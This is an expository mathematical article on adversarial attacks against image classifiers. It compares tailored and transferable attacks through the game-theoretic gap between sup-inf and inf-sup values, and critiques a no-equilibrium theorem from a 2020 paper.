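# Transferable and tailored adversarial attacks, and the sup-inf versus inf-sup gap in robust classification

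## What is the difference between attacking a known and an unknown classifier?

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. For example, an attacker can change a photograph's pixel values too slightly for a person to notice, yet cause a network that had labelled the picture correctly to give it another label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used such changes to make AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label a series of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

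In a tailored attack, the attacker knows the classifier and optimises the change to the input against it. In a transferable attack, the attacker chooses the change without knowing the classifier and wants it to succeed against a whole class of them. Knowing the classifier can never hurt the attacker, but whether it helps, and by how much, depends on the classifiers and the data. Game theory makes this question precise.

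### Error rate, budget and adversarial risk

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its true label and $h$ for the classifier, a function that takes $x$ and returns a label. Inputs and labels come in pairs from some probability distribution. The error rate of $h$ (its "risk", in the technical literature) is the probability of a wrong label on a random pair:

$$R(h) = \Pr[h(x) \neq y].$$

The attacker may replace $x$ with another input $x'$, as long as the distance between them is at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. For images, distance usually means either the largest change to any single pixel value or the straight-line distance between the two images treated as lists of numbers. The budget is a proxy for the attacker's actual goal, which is a change that nobody can see. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial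 attacks* that the set of invisible changes is hard to characterize, but a small enough distance is sufficient to make a change invisible.

Adversarial risk is the error rate of $h$ when the attacker moves every input, within the budget, in the way that is worst for $h$. In the notation of Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, specialised to counting errors, it is

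$$R_\varepsilon(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x') \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{h(x') \neq y\}\Big].$$

The term in curly brackets is 1 when the classifier's label is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the formula gives the share of inputs that have at least one point within the budget that the classifier mislabels. Suppose a classifier sorts 100 photographs into cats and dogs and gets 5 wrong, and that 30 of the other 95 have an altered version within the budget that it gets wrong. Its error rate on these photographs is 5% and its adversarial risk is 35%.

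Real classifiers without any defence do much worse than that. Pinot and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, and let the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy fell from 88% to zero. An experiment like this gives only a lower bound on adversarial risk, because a better search might find misclassified points that this one missed. In this case, a better search could not have found more, since accuracy on the test images was already zero.

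A simple recipe for a tailored attack shows where knowledge of the classifier comes in. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from the cost $J$ that the network's training tries to make small, with $\theta$ standing for the network's weights. The gradient of $J$ with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the cost. The attacker then moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

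$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1, this one step raised a simple handwritten-digit classifier's error rate to 99.9%. On GoogLeNet, a much larger network for photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label of an image with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. But an attacker who does not have the weights $\theta$ cannot compute the gradient, and a different network has a different gradient.

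### The two orders of play

Attack and defence form a two-player game. The defender chooses a classifier $h$ from some class $\mathcal{H}$, for example all networks with a given architecture. The attacker chooses an attack $\varphi$, a rule that assigns to every labelled input a replacement within the budget. The score is the error rate that results:

$$R(h, \varphi) = \Pr[h(\varphi(x,y)) \neq y].$$

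The attacker wants the score high and the defender wants it low. Whatever one gains the other loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

What remains is who chooses first. If the defender does, the outcome is the inf-sup value:

$$\inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \sup_{\varphi} \; R(h, \varphi).$$

The symbols sup and inf (supremum and infimum) work like maximum and minimum, but also cover cases where a player can get as close as desired to a best score without reaching it. The outer symbol belongs to the player who moves first. Here, the defender commits to a classifier, then the attacker studies it and tailors the attack. The inner part of the formula is the adversarial risk of $h$, so the inf-sup value is the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier in the class.

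Swapping the two symbols gives the sup-inf value:

$$\sup_{\varphi} \; \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; R(h, \varphi).$$

When the classifier is unknown, the attacker commits to an attack first, and the defender then picks the classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ that performs best against it. The sup-inf value is the highest score the attacker can guarantee against the whole class. It is pessimistic for the attacker, because the operator of a real system usually chooses a model without seeing the attacker's altered images. A transferable attack may therefore score much higher than this value against a typical target.

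The sup-inf value never exceeds the inf-sup value, and the proof, which Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, give for games in general, takes three lines:

1. For any attack $\varphi_0$ and any classifier $h_0$, $\;\inf_h R(h, \varphi_0) \le R(h_0, \varphi_0) \le \sup_\varphi R(h_0, \varphi)$.
2. The left end does not depend on $h_0$ and the right end does not depend on $\varphi_0$, so every possible left end is at most every possible right end.
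3. Taking the largest left end and the smallest right end gives $\;\sup_\varphi \inf_h R(h, \varphi) \le \inf_h \sup_\varphi R(h, \varphi)$.

The argument does not depend on any properties of images, networks or distances. Mathematicians call the result weak duality, and the Stanford CS221 lecture notes *Games* state it as "going second is no worse". The gap is the inf-sup value minus the sup-inf value. It is never negative, but the proof does not show whether it is zero.

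The size of the gap depends on the class $\mathcal{H}$. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains only one classifier, the attacker knows which classifier it faces, so both values equal that classifier's adversarial risk. A gap can occur when $\mathcal{H}$ contains as few as two classifiers.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the smallest standard example of a strict inequality. Two players each show one side of a coin, and the attacker wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ.

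| Attacker's score | Defender shows heads | Defender shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Attacker shows tails | −1 | +1 |

If the attacker has to show a coin first, the defender shows the opposite side and the attacker gets −1, the sup-inf value. If the defender goes first, the attacker copies the defender and gets +1, the inf-sup value. The gap is 2. *Zero-Sum Games* (Endriss, 2024) uses the same comparison to show that the order matters.

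A photograph of a cat might have two altered copies, A and B, both within the perturbation budget, where one classifier gets only A wrong and another gets only B wrong. An attacker who knows which classifier is in use can always pick the copy that fools it, so the inf-sup value is 1. If the attacker must commit to a copy first, the defender can choose the classifier that gets it right, so the sup-inf value is 0.

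In game theory, a best response is the best choice for one player once the other player's choice is fixed. In matching pennies, the attacker's best response to heads is heads, and the defender's is tails. A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player would gain by switching alone. A pure strategy is a single fixed choice. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because in each of the four outcomes the loser would have won by showing the other side.

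If an equilibrium exists, the gap is zero, so a positive gap rules one out. Suppose $h^*$ and $\varphi^*$ are best responses to each other. The defender can choose $h^*$ to limit the risk under any attack to at most $R(h^*, \varphi^*)$, and the attacker can choose $\varphi^*$ to guarantee at least that risk against any classifier. The inf-sup value is therefore at most $R(h^*, \varphi^*)$, and the sup-inf value is at least $R(h^*, \varphi^*)$. Since the sup-inf value never exceeds the inf-sup value, the two are equal.

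A mixed strategy is a random draw among several choices, with odds the player fixes beforehand. Suppose the attacker in matching pennies tosses the coin instead of choosing a side. The defender may know that the odds are even but cannot see the toss, and so averages 0 with either side. The same holds with the roles reversed, so both values are now 0 and the order of play no longer matters.

This does not depend on the symmetry of the coins. Stanford's CS221 course uses the example of two-finger Morra, in which player A wins 2 if both players show one finger, wins 4 if both show two, and loses 3 otherwise. With pure strategies, A gets −3 by going first and 2 by going second. With mixed strategies, A shows one finger with probability 7/12 and averages −1/12 in either order. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixed strategies close this gap in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many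 choices. Classifiers and attacks usually come in infinite families, so the theorem alone does not show that the gap closes for them.

### What the attacker may know

"Known" and "unknown" are the two ends of a scale. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, distinguish three levels of access, which most of the literature uses in some form. (The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), likewise has separate sections on white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability.)

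With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its weights, and can use the gradient recipe unchanged. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs to the target, often a limited number, and observe its outputs. With no-box access, the attacker can't query the target at all, but knows a class of classifiers that includes it, has data similar to its training data, and can train a representative classifier from that class.

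It is tempting to equate black-box attacks with transferable ones, and I think much of the confusion in this area starts there.

An attacker can learn a lot about a classifier by querying it. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers on Amazon's and Google's commercial platforms without knowing how they worked internally. They sent each one 800 queries, trained a surrogate model (a stand-in that they could inspect) on the answers, tailored an attack to the surrogate and ran it on the target. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the altered inputs and Google's misclassified 88.94%. Because each surrogate was trained on its target's answers, the attacker was still aiming at a specific classifier, though indirectly. Bose and colleagues make the same point about black-box attacks in general.

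No-box access corresponds to the sup-inf problem, and Bose and colleagues model it as a game in which the attacker moves first. The difficulty of the attack depends on how much the attacker knows about the class of classifiers the target belongs to. This class can range from the target alone, which amounts to white-box access, to every network in a broad architectural family.

In most transfer experiments, the researcher tailors an attack to a surrogate, runs it on a few target models and reports how often it works. This success rate can be lower or higher than the sup-inf value. It can be lower because an attack built against the whole class might have done better than one built against a single surrogate. It can be higher because the targets did not adapt to the attack, and a defender who responded to it might have reduced its success rate.

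### Transferable attacks and universal perturbations

The word "universal" can also cause confusion. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), it describes a single pattern of pixel changes meant to alter a network's label on almost any natural image. The algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest change that moves the image across the network's decision boundary, then trims the pattern back to the allowed size. A pattern made this way for the VGG-F network changed the network's label on 93.7% of 50,000 images not used to compute it.

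Every step of that procedure uses the same network. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also distinguishes such a pattern, which generalises over images, from a transferable attack, which generalises over classifiers.

| | Works on one classifier | Works on many classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| A separate change for each image | Tailored attack | Transferable attack |
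| One change for all images | Universal perturbation | "Doubly universal" perturbation |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that patterns made to fool one network partly transfer to others. The pattern for VGG-19 changed the labels of more than 53% of images on each of five other networks, which is why they called such patterns doubly universal. The pattern for VGG-F changed only 42.1% on VGG-16. In the game between attacker and defender, though, the attacker can alter each image differently even when moving first, so the sup-inf value does not include the extra handicap of using one pattern for every image.

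### Where the question came from

Transfer was discovered at the same time as adversarial examples, and the same experiments showed that an attack is weaker against networks other than the one it was made for. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained small networks on each. Altered digits that fooled one network every time also fooled a network with a different architecture trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, but they fooled a network with the same architecture trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time. When the researchers increased the size of the changes from 0.06 to 0.1, those rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the same size caused errors less than 3% of the time.

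Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues showed that adversarial examples also transfer between quite different machine-learning techniques, though unevenly. Digits altered using five kinds of model fooled a decision tree between 47% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, and a deep neural network between less than 1% and 38% of the time.

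These were all measurements on particular models. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues connected them to the order of play by equating the search for a transferable attack with the sup-inf problem. They argued that, in a game that slightly penalizes the attacker for altering inputs, the sup-inf value is strictly lower than what a tailored attack can achieve.

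## Why can an attack that must work on every classifier be weaker?

A transferable attack can be weaker than a tailored one if the attacker is penalized for each altered input. An attacker who knows the classifier alters only the inputs whose predicted label will change. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to alter inputs that some classifiers will still get right, and is penalized for those as well. This penalty is central to the game Pinot and colleagues built in 2020. Their main theorem shows that the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, but the paper is not careful enough in deriving the strict gap it claims from this result.

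### A price on moving points

The game has two classes, plus and minus. Each classifier $h$ comes from a continuous function $g$ and labels an input $x$ plus if $g(x) > 0$ and minus if $g(x) < 0$. The points where $g(x) = 0$ make up the decision boundary, and an input on the boundary counts as an error whatever its class.

The attack $\varphi$ is now a pair of maps, $\varphi_+$ for plus inputs and $\varphi_-$ for minus inputs, because the attacker may want to push a plus input and a minus input at the same point in different directions. The two maps move all the inputs, and the classifier then has to label them at their new positions.

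The attacker's score is the error rate minus a charge for moving things:

$$S(h, \varphi) = R(h, \varphi) - \lambda\, \Omega(\varphi).$$

Here $R(h, \varphi)$ is the error rate under attack, as before, $\Omega(\varphi)$ measures how much the attacker moves, and $\lambda$ is a price strictly between 0 and 1. Pinot and colleagues study two versions of $\Omega$. The mass penalty is the share of inputs that the attacker alters at all, and the norm penalty is the average distance by which the attacker moves an input:

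$$\Omega_{\text{mass}}(\varphi) = \Pr[\varphi_y(x) \neq x], \qquad \Omega_{\text{norm}}(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}\,\|x - \varphi_y(x)\|.$$

In both versions a move longer than $\varepsilon$ costs an infinite amount, so the perturbation budget still applies. (Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, describe the penalty as a replacement for the budget, but the definitions contain both.)

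With the mass penalty and $\lambda = 0.2$, the attacker gains 1 for each error and loses 0.2 for each altered input, so it can alter up to five inputs per extra error without lowering its score. The defender cannot affect the penalty, because $\Omega$ does not depend on $h$, so it only tries to keep the error rate low.

### How each player answers the other

Suppose the attacker knows $h$ and is deciding whether to move a single plus input. If $h$ already gets the input wrong, the attacker has no reason to move it. If $h$ labels everything within distance $\varepsilon$ of it plus, no permitted move will cause an error, so the attacker again leaves it alone. The attacker gains from moving the input only if $h$ gets it right but would get it wrong at some point within distance $\varepsilon$. Under the mass penalty, that gain is $1 - \lambda$, which is positive.

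This is the paper's Lemma 2, and Lemma 1 is the analogous result for the norm penalty, differing in where the inputs end up. The mass penalty is the same for every move, so the attacker can move an input to any point across the boundary and within the budget. The norm penalty is smaller for shorter moves, so the attacker moves each input only as far as the nearest point of the boundary. The gain is then 1 minus $\lambda$ times the distance, which stays positive because of the paper's assumption that $\varepsilon \le 1$.

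In either case, a tailored attack moves the inputs it can flip and no others. Under the mass penalty, its score is therefore

$$\sup_\varphi S(h, \varphi) = R(h) + (1 - \lambda)\, M(h),$$

where $R(h)$ is the error rate without any attack and $M(h)$ is the share of inputs that $h$ gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary for the attacker to flip. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, split adversarial risk in the same way, into the ordinary error rate plus the mass in a strip along the boundary. In the notation used here, $R_\varepsilon(h) = R(h) + M(h)$. Substituting this gives

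$$\sup_\varphi S(h, \varphi) = \lambda R(h) + (1 - \lambda) R_\varepsilon(h),$$

so a defender who moves first is minimising a weighted average of the ordinary error rate and the adversarial risk.

Lemma 3 describes the defender's best response to a fixed attack. In any region that the classifier labels plus, plus inputs must be at least as common as minus inputs after the attack. Otherwise the defender could relabel that region and make fewer errors. When the attacked distributions of both classes have densities, the best response is the Bayes classifier, which picks the more likely class at every point. Pinot and colleagues need the more general wording because, under the norm penalty, the attack moves a positive share of inputs exactly onto the boundary, where no density exists.

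### Why no pair of choices is stable

Theorem 1 states that no classifier and attack can be best responses to each other. It assumes that the data have full support, meaning that inputs of both classes can occur in every part of the input space. The proof starts with an arbitrary classifier $h$, a best attack $\varphi$ against it, and a strip just on the plus side of the boundary.

1. The plus inputs in the strip are correct and within reach of the boundary, so the attacker moves all of them out.
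2. The minus inputs in the strip are already errors, so the attacker leaves them there. Because of full support, there are some.
3. After the attack, the strip contains minus inputs and no plus inputs, but $h$ labels it plus. By Lemma 3, $h$ is not a best response to $\varphi$.

The defender does better by moving the boundary to the far side of the strip, but the best attack on the new classifier then empties a new strip, and so on without end. (Pinot and colleagues draw a consequence for defences that train a model on its own adversarial examples.)

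The second step fails without full support. Suppose that all the plus inputs are more than $2\varepsilon$ away from all the minus inputs. The attacker then can't move any input across a boundary halfway between them, so its best response is to do nothing, and both values are zero. It is hard to say whether full support holds for real images. It would mean that every neighbourhood of a clear photograph of a cat has a nonzero probability of containing an image whose true label is "dog".

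The proof also assumes that $h$ has a boundary, but the game allows constant classifiers, which give every input the same label and so have no boundary. Suppose the plus and minus inputs have the same distribution, but 90% of all inputs are plus. The classifier that labels every input plus has an error rate of 10%, and no attack can change that, so the attacker's best response is to do nothing. When the attacker does nothing, no classifier has a lower error rate, so these two choices are an equilibrium even though the data have full support. Pinot's doctoral thesis, *On the impact of randomization on robustness in machine learning*, sets constant classifiers aside as trivially robust but inaccurate, which is reasonable for most data. But in this example no other classifier is more accurate, so Theorem 1 needs an exception for such cases.

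### A worked example

A case with only three positions, −1, 0 and 1 on a line, is small enough to solve completely. All the minus inputs sit at 0 and make up half of the data. A quarter of the data are plus inputs at −1, and the remaining quarter are plus inputs at 1. The budget is 1, so a plus input can stay where it is or move to 0, while a minus input can stay or move to either side. The price is $\lambda = 0.2$ per unit of mass moved. Every possible move has length 1, so the mass penalty and the norm penalty come to the same thing. (Meunier and colleagues use the same data, without a price, to illustrate a point about randomised classifiers.)

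The example violates the theorem's full-support assumption, since minus inputs never occur at −1 or 1. Its two values come from direct calculation, not from the theorem.

If the attacker moves first, it can move both groups of plus inputs to 0. Position 0 then holds all the data, half plus and half minus, so every classifier gets exactly half of it wrong, whichever label it gives to 0. Moving half the mass incurs a penalty of 0.1, so the attacker scores 0.4 against every classifier.

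No other attack guarantees more. Suppose an attack moves a total mass $m$. The defender can answer with the classifier that is perfect on unaltered data (plus at −1, minus at 0, plus at 1). It can be wrong only on inputs that the attacker has moved, so its error rate is at most $m$. Alternatively, the defender can answer with a constant classifier, whose error rate is 1/2 whatever the attacker does. The guaranteed score is therefore at most

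$$\min(m, \tfrac{1}{2}) - \lambda m.$$

This is largest at $m = 1/2$, which gives a sup-inf value of $(1 - \lambda)/2$. For $\lambda = 0.2$, the value is 0.4.

If the defender goes first, it can choose from eight classifiers, one for each way of labelling the three positions. The best attack tailored to each classifier moves only the points whose classification will flip.

| Labels at −1, 0, 1 | Error rate without attack | What the attacker moves | Tailored score |
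|---|---|---|---|
| plus, plus, plus | 0.50 | nothing | 0.50 |
| minus, minus, minus | 0.50 | nothing | 0.50 |
| plus, minus, plus | 0 | everything | 0.80 |
| plus, plus, minus (or its mirror image) | 0.75 | nothing | 0.75 |
| plus, minus, minus (or its mirror image) | 0.25 | minus inputs, and plus inputs on the side labelled plus | 0.85 |
| minus, plus, minus | 1.00 | nothing | 1.00 |

At $\lambda = 0.2$, a tailored attack scores at least 0.5 against every classifier. For general $\lambda$, it scores $1 - \lambda$ against the classifier that is perfect on unaltered data, 1/2 against each of the two constant classifiers, and at least the smaller of these against any other classifier. The inf-sup value is therefore $\min(1/2,\, 1 - \lambda)$. It exceeds the sup-inf value by $\lambda/2$ when $\lambda$ is at most 1/2 and by $(1 - \lambda)/2$ when $\lambda$ is larger. This gap is 0.1 at $\lambda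 = 0.2$ and reaches its maximum of 1/4 at $\lambda = 1/2$.

The attack that scores 0.8 against the perfect classifier shows why an attack tailored to one classifier can fail against another. It moves the minus inputs from 0 to 1 and both groups of plus inputs to 0, so the perfect classifier gets every input wrong. But a classifier that labels 0 as plus and 1 as minus gets every moved input right. Against that classifier the attack scores −0.2, because it causes no errors and still incurs the penalty for moving every input.

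The transferable attack avoids this failure, but against some classifiers it loses 0.1 on moves that achieve nothing. "Always minus" misclassifies the plus inputs whether or not the attacker moves them. "Always plus" classifies them correctly either way, and its errors all come from minus inputs, which the attacker never moves. A tailored attacker facing either classifier would move nothing and keep the 0.1.

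At this value of $\lambda$, the gap comes entirely from the attacker's penalty. The defender gets half the inputs wrong whether it moves first, by picking a constant classifier, or second. The transferable attack therefore causes as many errors as the tailored one but incurs a larger penalty. This changes when $\lambda$ exceeds 1/2. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the defender's best first move is the classifier that is perfect on unaltered data. A tailored attack then makes it wrong on every input, for a score of 0.4, while the transferable attack still causes errors on only half of them, for a score of 0.2.

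### From no equilibrium to a strict gap

Pinot and colleagues call the main consequence of Theorem 1 "no free lunch for transferable attacks". They reason that, since the game has no pure equilibrium, the inequality between the two values is always strict:

$$\sup_\varphi \inf_h S(h, \varphi) < \inf_h \sup_\varphi S(h, \varphi).$$

An attack meant to succeed against every classifier would then always be less effective than one tailored to a given classifier, so the attacker would have to trade effectiveness for transferability. The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that an attack that works on all classifiers is never optimal against any of them. This is true in the three-position example, where the transferable attack scores 0.4 and a tailored attack scores at least 0.5. The theorem alone implies only that an attack cannot be optimal against a classifier that is itself a best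 response to that attack. It does not rule out an attack that transfers well and is also optimal against some badly chosen classifier.

The proof of the strict inequality has a gap. An equilibrium makes the two values equal, but equal values do not guarantee an equilibrium. Suppose that both values equal $V$, that some attack $\varphi^*$ attains the sup-inf value, and that some classifier $h^*$ attains the inf-sup value. Then $\varphi^*$ scores at least $V$ against every classifier, and no attack scores more than $V$ against $h^*$. So $\varphi^*$ scores exactly $V$ against $h^*$, neither player can gain by switching, and the pair is an equilibrium. Theorem 1 rules that out, so the values must differ if both $\varphi^*$ and $h^*$ exist. If either does not exist, this argument does not apply.

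The sup-inf and inf-sup values can be equal even when a game has no equilibrium. For example, suppose the defender wants a low score and names any number greater than 0, which becomes the score whatever the attacker does. Both values are 0 because the defender can get arbitrarily close to 0, but there is no equilibrium because the defender could always have named a smaller number.

The paper's lemmas describe the best attack on a fixed classifier, which solves the inner supremum of the inf-sup problem. Neither the main text nor the appendix, which proves only Theorem 1, shows that a defender who moves first has a best classifier, or that an attacker who moves first has a best attack.

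Three of the five authors returned to the subject a year later with Meunier and Scetbon. Meunier and colleagues state that a pair is an equilibrium exactly when each strategy solves its own player's problem and the two values are equal. In their game an optimal attack always exists, but an optimal defence may not. Their game has no penalty on moves and allows randomised classifiers, so their result does not repair the earlier claim. Pydi and Jog also work without a penalty, and for one broad family of input spaces they prove that the two values are equal without guaranteeing that any classifier attains the best value. The possibility that undermines the inference therefore remains open in closely related games.

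### Can the strict inequality be saved?

Pinot and colleagues' second theorem shows that for any deterministic classifier $h$, a suitable random choice between $h$ and one other classifier has a strictly lower tailored score than $h$. (Like the first theorem, it overlooks constant classifiers.) Against any fixed attack, the mixture's score is an average of the two classifiers' scores, so at least one of them has a score no higher than the mixture's. The sup-inf value is therefore at most the mixture's tailored score, which is strictly below that of $h$. If $h$ attains the inf-sup value, the gap is positive. This argument holds whether or not a best transferable attack exists.

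A best classifier for the defender still has to exist. Bungert and colleagues prove that one does, under technical conditions, when moves carry no penalty. The defender's problem with the mass penalty has the same form, except that the mass in the strip counts for $1 - \lambda$ instead of 1. A similar proof may well work there, but their theorem as stated does not cover this case. Their theorem also allows classifiers with more irregular regions than Pinot and colleagues do.

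It is also possible to avoid the question of existence by looking at near-equilibria, pairs in which neither player could gain more than some small amount $\delta$ by switching. Equal values always imply near-equilibria for every $\delta > 0$, whether or not the optima exist. To prove a strict gap, it is enough to rule these out for small $\delta$. Pinot and colleagues do not take this route, but their proof of Theorem 1 can be adapted to it under somewhat stronger assumptions:

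- The inputs fill a bounded region such as the cube of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1.
- Each class has a density of at least some positive constant everywhere in that region.
- The attacker pays the mass penalty.

If an attack is nearly optimal against $h$, it must move almost all the plus inputs out of the strip on the plus side of the boundary and leave almost all the minus inputs there. If $h$ is nearly optimal against the attack, that strip cannot contain many more minus inputs than plus inputs after the attack, so it must have contained very few minus inputs before it. By the same reasoning, the strip on the minus side contained very few plus inputs. But the two strips together cover a ball of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around any point of the boundary, or at least the part of the ball inside the cube. However the boundary divides that ball, the minus inputs on its plus side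 and the plus inputs on its minus side add up to at least a fixed share of the data. For small enough $\delta$ this is a contradiction, unless $h$ is constant and so has no boundary.

That leaves the constant classifiers, and the calculation from the three-position example handles them. Write $p$ for the share of the rarer class, which is the error rate of the better constant classifier, and $B$ for the lowest error rate that any classifier can approach on unaltered data. Against an attack that moves mass $m$, the defender can hold the error rate to $p$ with the constant classifier, or to about $B + m$ with the best ordinary one. The sup-inf value is therefore at most

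$$\max_m \big[\min(p,\, B + m) - \lambda m\big] = p - \lambda (p - B).$$

If a constant classifier is the defender's best first move, the inf-sup value is $p$, and the gap is at least $\lambda(p - B)$. This bound is zero only if no classifier beats the constant one on unaltered data, as in the 90% example above. Under these assumptions, Pinot and colleagues' conclusion is right except in that case, although Theorem 1 alone does not imply it.

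### Is the price realistic?

Everything so far depends on $\lambda$ being greater than zero. Pinot and colleagues justify the mass penalty as a model of real situations where the defender looks for signs of attack in the classifier's failures, so an attacker who causes too many failures risks discovery. This fits a tailored attack well, since every input it moves becomes a failure, but it fits a transferable attack less well, since some of its moves may be wasted. A defender who only counts failures would not notice a wasted move, yet the penalty still counts it in full. The mass penalty better describes a defender who can sometimes recognise an altered input as such, or an attacker for whom each alteration takes work, such as someone who has to put a sticker on every road sign.

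The norm penalty is harder to justify. It comes from an attack by Carlini and Wagner (2017), which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. But the budget is already meant to keep changes invisible, and making an invisible change smaller has no obvious benefit for the attacker.

Most work on robustness does not penalise the attacker for altering inputs. The usual measure, adversarial risk, counts an error in full however many inputs the attacker had to alter. One of the two attacks in Pinot and colleagues' own experiments likewise maximises the classifier's loss within the budget, without this penalty. Later papers sometimes overlook the difference. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) cites the 2020 result as showing that the deterministic game without a penalty does not always have a pure equilibrium, but Theorem 1 is about the game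 with a penalty. Meunier and colleagues, by contrast, note that the earlier findings depend on how the attacker is defined.

The penalty $\lambda$ for each altered input also limits how large the gap can be. Suppose the sup-inf and inf-sup values are equal without the penalty, as Pydi and Jog prove for two classes when the classifier's regions can have any shape. Call the common value $V$, and let $m$ be the share of inputs that the best transferable attack alters when there is no penalty. With the penalty, that attack still guarantees $V - \lambda m$. The inf-sup value is at most $V$, because the penalty can only lower the attacker's score, so the gap is at most $\lambda m$. The three-position example reaches this limit for penalties up to 1/2, with $m = 1/2$ and a gap of $\lambda/2$. For an attacker who would alter a thousand inputs to cause one more error, $\lambda$ is 0.001, and not knowing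 the classifier lowers the attacker's score by at most 0.001.

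## When does the order of moves not matter?

The order of moves doesn't matter in any two-class problem where altering inputs carries no penalty and the defender may choose any classifier. The defender's errors then come from overlap between the classes. When the attacker can move a plus input and a minus input to the same point, every classifier gets at least one of them wrong there. The attacker can find such pairs from the data without knowing the classifier.

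### Pairing inputs across the classes

Suppose the two classes are equally common, and pair each plus input with a minus input until none are left over. (For continuous data, a pairing is a joint distribution of one plus input and one minus input, which mathematicians call a coupling.) If the two inputs in a pair are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, each can move by $\varepsilon$ and meet the other halfway. Let $D$ be the smallest share of pairs that any pairing $\pi$ leaves farther apart than that:

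$$D = \inf_{\pi} \Pr_{(x,x') \sim \pi}\big[d(x,x') > 2\varepsilon\big].$$

This is an optimal-transport cost, the lowest price of turning one distribution into another. Here the price is 1 for each unit of mass that travels farther than $2\varepsilon$, and shorter trips are free. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that $D$ determines the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier:

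$$\inf_h R_\varepsilon(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D).$$

One half of the proof uses an attack that moves both inputs of every close pair in the best pairing to their midpoint and leaves the other inputs alone. Any label a classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for one of the two inputs. Close pairs make up a share $1 - D$ of all pairs, so every classifier has an error rate of at least $\frac{1}{2}(1 - D)$. The pairing does not depend on the classifier, so the attack is transferable and the same lower bound holds for the sup-inf value.

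The other half is to construct a classifier. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) does this with a short argument based on Strassen's theorem, a classical result about couplings. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the distributions of plus and minus inputs, and let $A^{2\varepsilon}$ be the set of points within $2\varepsilon$ of a region $A$. By Strassen's theorem, $D$ is the supremum of $p_+(A) - p_-(A^{2\varepsilon})$ over closed regions $A$. Given such a region, the defender labels every point within $\varepsilon$ of $A$ plus and every other point minus.

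1. Plus inputs inside $A$ are safe, because every point within $\varepsilon$ of them has the label plus.
2. Minus inputs more than $2\varepsilon$ from $A$ are safe, because after any permitted move they are still more than $\varepsilon$ from $A$.
3. The adversarial risk is therefore at most $\frac{1}{2}\big[1 - p_+(A) + p_-(A^{2\varepsilon})\big]$, which a suitable $A$ brings as close as desired to $\frac{1}{2}(1 - D)$.

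So the inf-sup value is at most $\frac{1}{2}(1 - D)$ and the sup-inf value is at least that. The sup-inf value never exceeds the inf-sup value, so both equal $\frac{1}{2}(1 - D)$.

In 2022, Pydi and Jog extended the result to classes of unequal size. Both values are then equal to the largest mass of plus inputs that can meet an equal mass of minus inputs, and the surplus of the commoner class stays unpaired. (With three or more classes, conflicts can involve more than two inputs at once, and pairs no longer account for all of them.)

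### A Gaussian example

Suppose the plus inputs are normally distributed with mean 1 and the minus inputs with mean −1, both with variance 1, and let $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Let $Q(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. With no attack, the best classifier puts its boundary at 0 and has an error rate of $Q(1) \approx 0.159$.

If the attacker moves first, it can shift every plus input left by 0.5 and every minus input right by 0.5. The means are then 0.5 and −0.5, and the best boundary is still at 0, but the error rate is $Q(0.5) \approx 0.309$. If the defender moves first and puts the boundary at 0, a tailored attack can make the classifier wrong on exactly the plus inputs below 0.5 and the minus inputs above −0.5, so the error rate is again $Q(0.5)$.

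Bhagoji and colleagues call the corresponding pairing "translate and pair in place". It matches each plus input with a minus input that lands on the same spot after the shift, so the two started exactly 1 apart. The two shifted bell curves share about 61.7% of their area, so $D \approx 0.383$, and the formula again gives 0.309.

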